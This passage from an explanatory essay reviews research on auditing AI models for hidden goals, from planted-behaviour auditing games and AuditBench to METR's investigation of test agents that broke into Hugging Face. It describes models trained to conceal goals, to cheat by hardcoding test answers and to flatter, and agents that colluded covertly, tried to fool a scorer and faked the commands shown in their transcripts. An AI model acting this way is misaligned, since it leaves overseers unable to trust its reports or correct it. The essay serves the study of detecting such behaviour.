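The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviors and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about flaws in reward models, which led the researcher to the artificial documents.

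Team 3 only sent the model text, although it could also have examined the model's internals without sparse autoencoders. It forced the model to begin its replies with what looked like a private note about what not to mention. After hundreds of these replies, the team noticed repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for an invented person's name happened to turn up one of the documents.

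Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors and never found their cause. It came close when it asked the model to rate, from 1 to 10, how much it told others what they wanted to hear, and the answers averaged 8.5. But the team could not rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly. The model's poem endings, for example, had never been rewarded, but the poems would have looked the same if they had been. The training data could have helped settle this, because they contained no examples of some of the habits.

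One failure is weak evidence about how often black-box audits fail, since even a method that works 95 percent of the time sometimes fails. If exactly one of the four teams had failed for reasons unrelated to its access, the chance of it being Team 4 would have been one in four. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic.

The failure shows that the model could keep its goal hidden through more than 70 hours of work by people trying to uncover it, which is what the researchers included the team to check. But it doesn't show that the outputs were insufficient, because Team 3 learned of the Oxford study from outputs alone, and the model could list all 52 flaws when someone asked about that study directly.

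The three successes are also limited evidence about access, because each team found documents that stated the flaws outright, about 450 of them among 4.5 million pieces of text. If a goal emerged from many small influences in training, the data might contain no such documents.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the same search many times. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One version slightly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another withheld information from users who might harm animals. Others flattered users or passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into their code.

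The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. Next, an automated system pressed the models to confess, and another model rewrote the confessions to remove the secret. Half of the models learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, which made them more secretive. The researchers made one model for each combination of behavior, planting method and hiding method, so the 14 behaviors yielded 56 models.

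The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. The researchers varied its other tools and ran it 16 times on each model with each set. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
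| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the models' inputs and outputs. Five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, the less secretive models trained on documents. On the more secretive models, they lowered it by nearly 4 points.

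This is encouraging for black-box auditors, but the best tools require more than ordinary chat access. A company that provides only its assistant's finished replies may not let an outsider write the start of a reply or have the model generate the user's messages. The agent that could only chat found the behavior in about a third of runs, even with ten guesses.

Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group but 22.2 percent on the hardest, which consisted of the more secretive models trained on conversations. On that group, no additional tool improved on plain chat by more than about 2 points.

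In one planted behavior, a model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. A log with no Anthropic users would contain no trace of this. The agent rarely discovered the behavior by chatting. When it had the less secretive models write the user's messages, they often invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then found the favoritism in 29 of 32 runs.

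All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. An auditor also needs that false positive rate to know how much to trust a report. Suppose the agent names a certain behavior in 58 percent of runs on models that have it and in 29 percent of runs on models that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a report of that behavior only doubles the odds that the model has it.

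### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without a helper, the agent never used that tool. When it could force the opening of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

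Other tools distracted the agent. Models that the researchers steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false reports. Agents that received summaries of earlier test conversations asked only about a third as many questions of their own.

The agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. In the model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It also read descriptions of a model that became more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and concluded that the model was trying to please the user.

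An auditor who suspects that a lender stops at 420 approvals for group B can check by counting the approvals. Without that suspicion, she first has to think of this pattern among all those a log might contain. Goal-directedness scores have the same limitation.

### Testing a list of suspicions

If the auditor does have a list of possible goals, she may be able to test them on outputs that look innocent. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) does this using likelihood ratios from a base model, which is a language model before developers train it to act as an assistant. A base model predicts text, so it can estimate how probable an answer would be from a particular kind of speaker.

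In the main test, Amram told a small model, Olmo 3 7B, that it had a secret desire to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore be helpful and honest. The model answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier. Amram removed any answers that seemed suspicious. The base model then scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description:

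Λ = Σ [ln *P*(answer | question, harmful description) − ln *P*(answer | question, neutral description)].

A high total across a set of answers favors the harmful description. A single answer is usually weak evidence. In a related test comparing secret harm with a secret wish for friendship, one harmless-looking answer about a lazy teammate scored 0.7, meaning it was about twice as probable under the harmful description.

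A set of 30 answers from the secretly harmful model outscored a set from the ordinary model 94 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When Amram simply asked language models to tell the two kinds of answer apart, the comparable figures were 48 percent for GPT-4.1 and 36 percent for the model that had written the answers. A base model from another family, Qwen, still reached 82 percent. An auditor could therefore apply the method to a log of conversations without sending the system new questions or accessing its internals.

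It is less clear that the method detected a goal. When the secretly harmful model had opportunities to do harm, a judge rated its answers harmful no more often than the ordinary model's. The base model may have recognized how an instruction changed the wording of the answers, even though the instruction had not given the secretly harmful model a goal it would act on.

The method also depends heavily on the auditor's list of possible instructions. With six to choose from, it picked the right one 56 percent of the time after 30 answers, compared with 17 percent for guessing. But Amram had to leave out the description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model favored it for almost anything an assistant wrote. Two vague descriptions, "The assistant has a hidden intention" and a longer version of it, mostly detected that the model had received some instruction, even an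 open one to love owls.

Amram's models received their secrets as instructions just before they answered, and secrets learned in training may be harder to find. Amram cites 2026 work by Lamerton and Roger in which black-box audits largely failed on a model trained to have a narrow secret loyalty.

### Finding objectives without a list

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to generate the list automatically. Earlier experiments with inverse reinforcement learning on language models recovered numerical rewards, while this method describes objectives in plain English. It compares a model's responses at successive stages of training and repeats four steps:

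1. Find prompts where the current list of objectives predicts the reward poorly.
2. Ask a language model to describe how the responses to those prompts changed during training.
3. Choose the description that most improves the predictions.
4. Keep it if other language models can apply it consistently and the behavior follows a smooth trend.

Chen and colleagues trained new models on the objectives they had found, and these models consistently earned more than 90 percent of the true reward that the original models had earned. In a separate test, they used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness that also encouraged permissive answers about illegal or unethical acts. Their method listed a misaligned objective in 58.8 percent of 34 trials, while asking a language model for a complete list in one attempt never did.

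In the example, the objective about illegal acts has a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for practical advice. A list of objectives could therefore predict most of the reward and still omit the one that matters most to an auditor.

This method requires versions of the model from throughout its training and the reward for each response, and an outside auditor normally has neither. With only the first and last versions, it found serious misaligned behavior in one of four trials, compared with three of four with the whole series.

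### What the auditor hears beforehand

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) examined whether records of past behavior help an automated auditor choose better tests. The study used Petri, a program in which one language model invents a situation, a second responds, and others score the response from 1 to 10. It measured whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks.

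Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok 4.5 did, with neither auditor given additional material. Giving the Grok auditor a real software project as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving it transcripts of Grok's earlier behavior on a similar test raised the score to 9.1. The audited model was the same throughout, so much of the difference came from the situations the auditors invented.

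The transcripts came with a short summary of the test that had produced them. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the summary, most of the increase in scores remained. The auditors had apparently benefited more from a description of how to tempt a model than from the record of what this model had done. With a different version of the cheating task, the transcripts made little difference. Neither kind of material consistently affected scores for the other two behaviors, which were going along with harmful requests and giving in to a user's bad ideas.

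A score from a single automated audit is hard to interpret as a fact about the system. Someone comparing two systems would at least need to use the same auditor and instructions for both, and could learn more by trying several auditors on each.

### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that emerge on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained in each behavior separately, and cite research showing that such narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that documents stating the secret may have made their game unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data. The auditors in both experiments also knew they were looking for something.

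In other ways, planted goals may be harder to find than accidental ones. Both groups trained their models to keep the goals secret after noticing that the models sometimes confessed. A goal that arises by accident might come without such training, and asking the model about it could then be enough. The difficulty also depends heavily on the training method, as the gap between 51.3 and 22.2 percent in AuditBench shows, and nobody knows which method best resembles how a real hidden goal would arise.

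A system may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being audited. Slater and colleagues describe this as a growing concern as models become more capable.

### Inferring the motive for a real attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had planted a goal in the agents for investigators to find. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to establish why they had done it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

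The test required each agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. Although the agents were supposed to work separately, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. They might have wanted solutions to their tasks, or information about the automated scorer to help them fool it.

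Besides a log of the attack, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and the reasoning they wrote before acting. METR used AI models to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so at least 86 showed both. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or other attempts for about 30 percent. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

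Actions alone would have supported part of this inference. Some agents set up scripts to report back when the scorer opened a file, even though they risked failing their own tasks and would no longer be running when the report arrived. An agent interested only in its own solution would have had little reason to do that. But either motive could lead an agent to search Hugging Face's private data, so a log of the break-in would have been poor evidence of which one an agent had. The shared messages would have helped, because many discussed the scorer openly. METR estimated each agent's main motive from its written reasoning, which an outsider with only a deployed system's outputs may never see.

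Without the reasoning, the agents' actions could also have misled an observer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret strings without breaking into anything. They kept looking for other ways to cheat because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the strings alone would have earned full marks. An observer who knew this, but not what the agents believed, could have concluded that they weren't trying to get a high score. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, since the same behavior can come from having a different goal or from being mistaken about how to reach the assumed one.

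Even the record of actions was not entirely reliable. Agents trying to fool the scorer they imagined developed a way to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such substitutions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the ones it found were small tests that were easy to recognize, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests they may have learned not to worry about it because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on what they write there.
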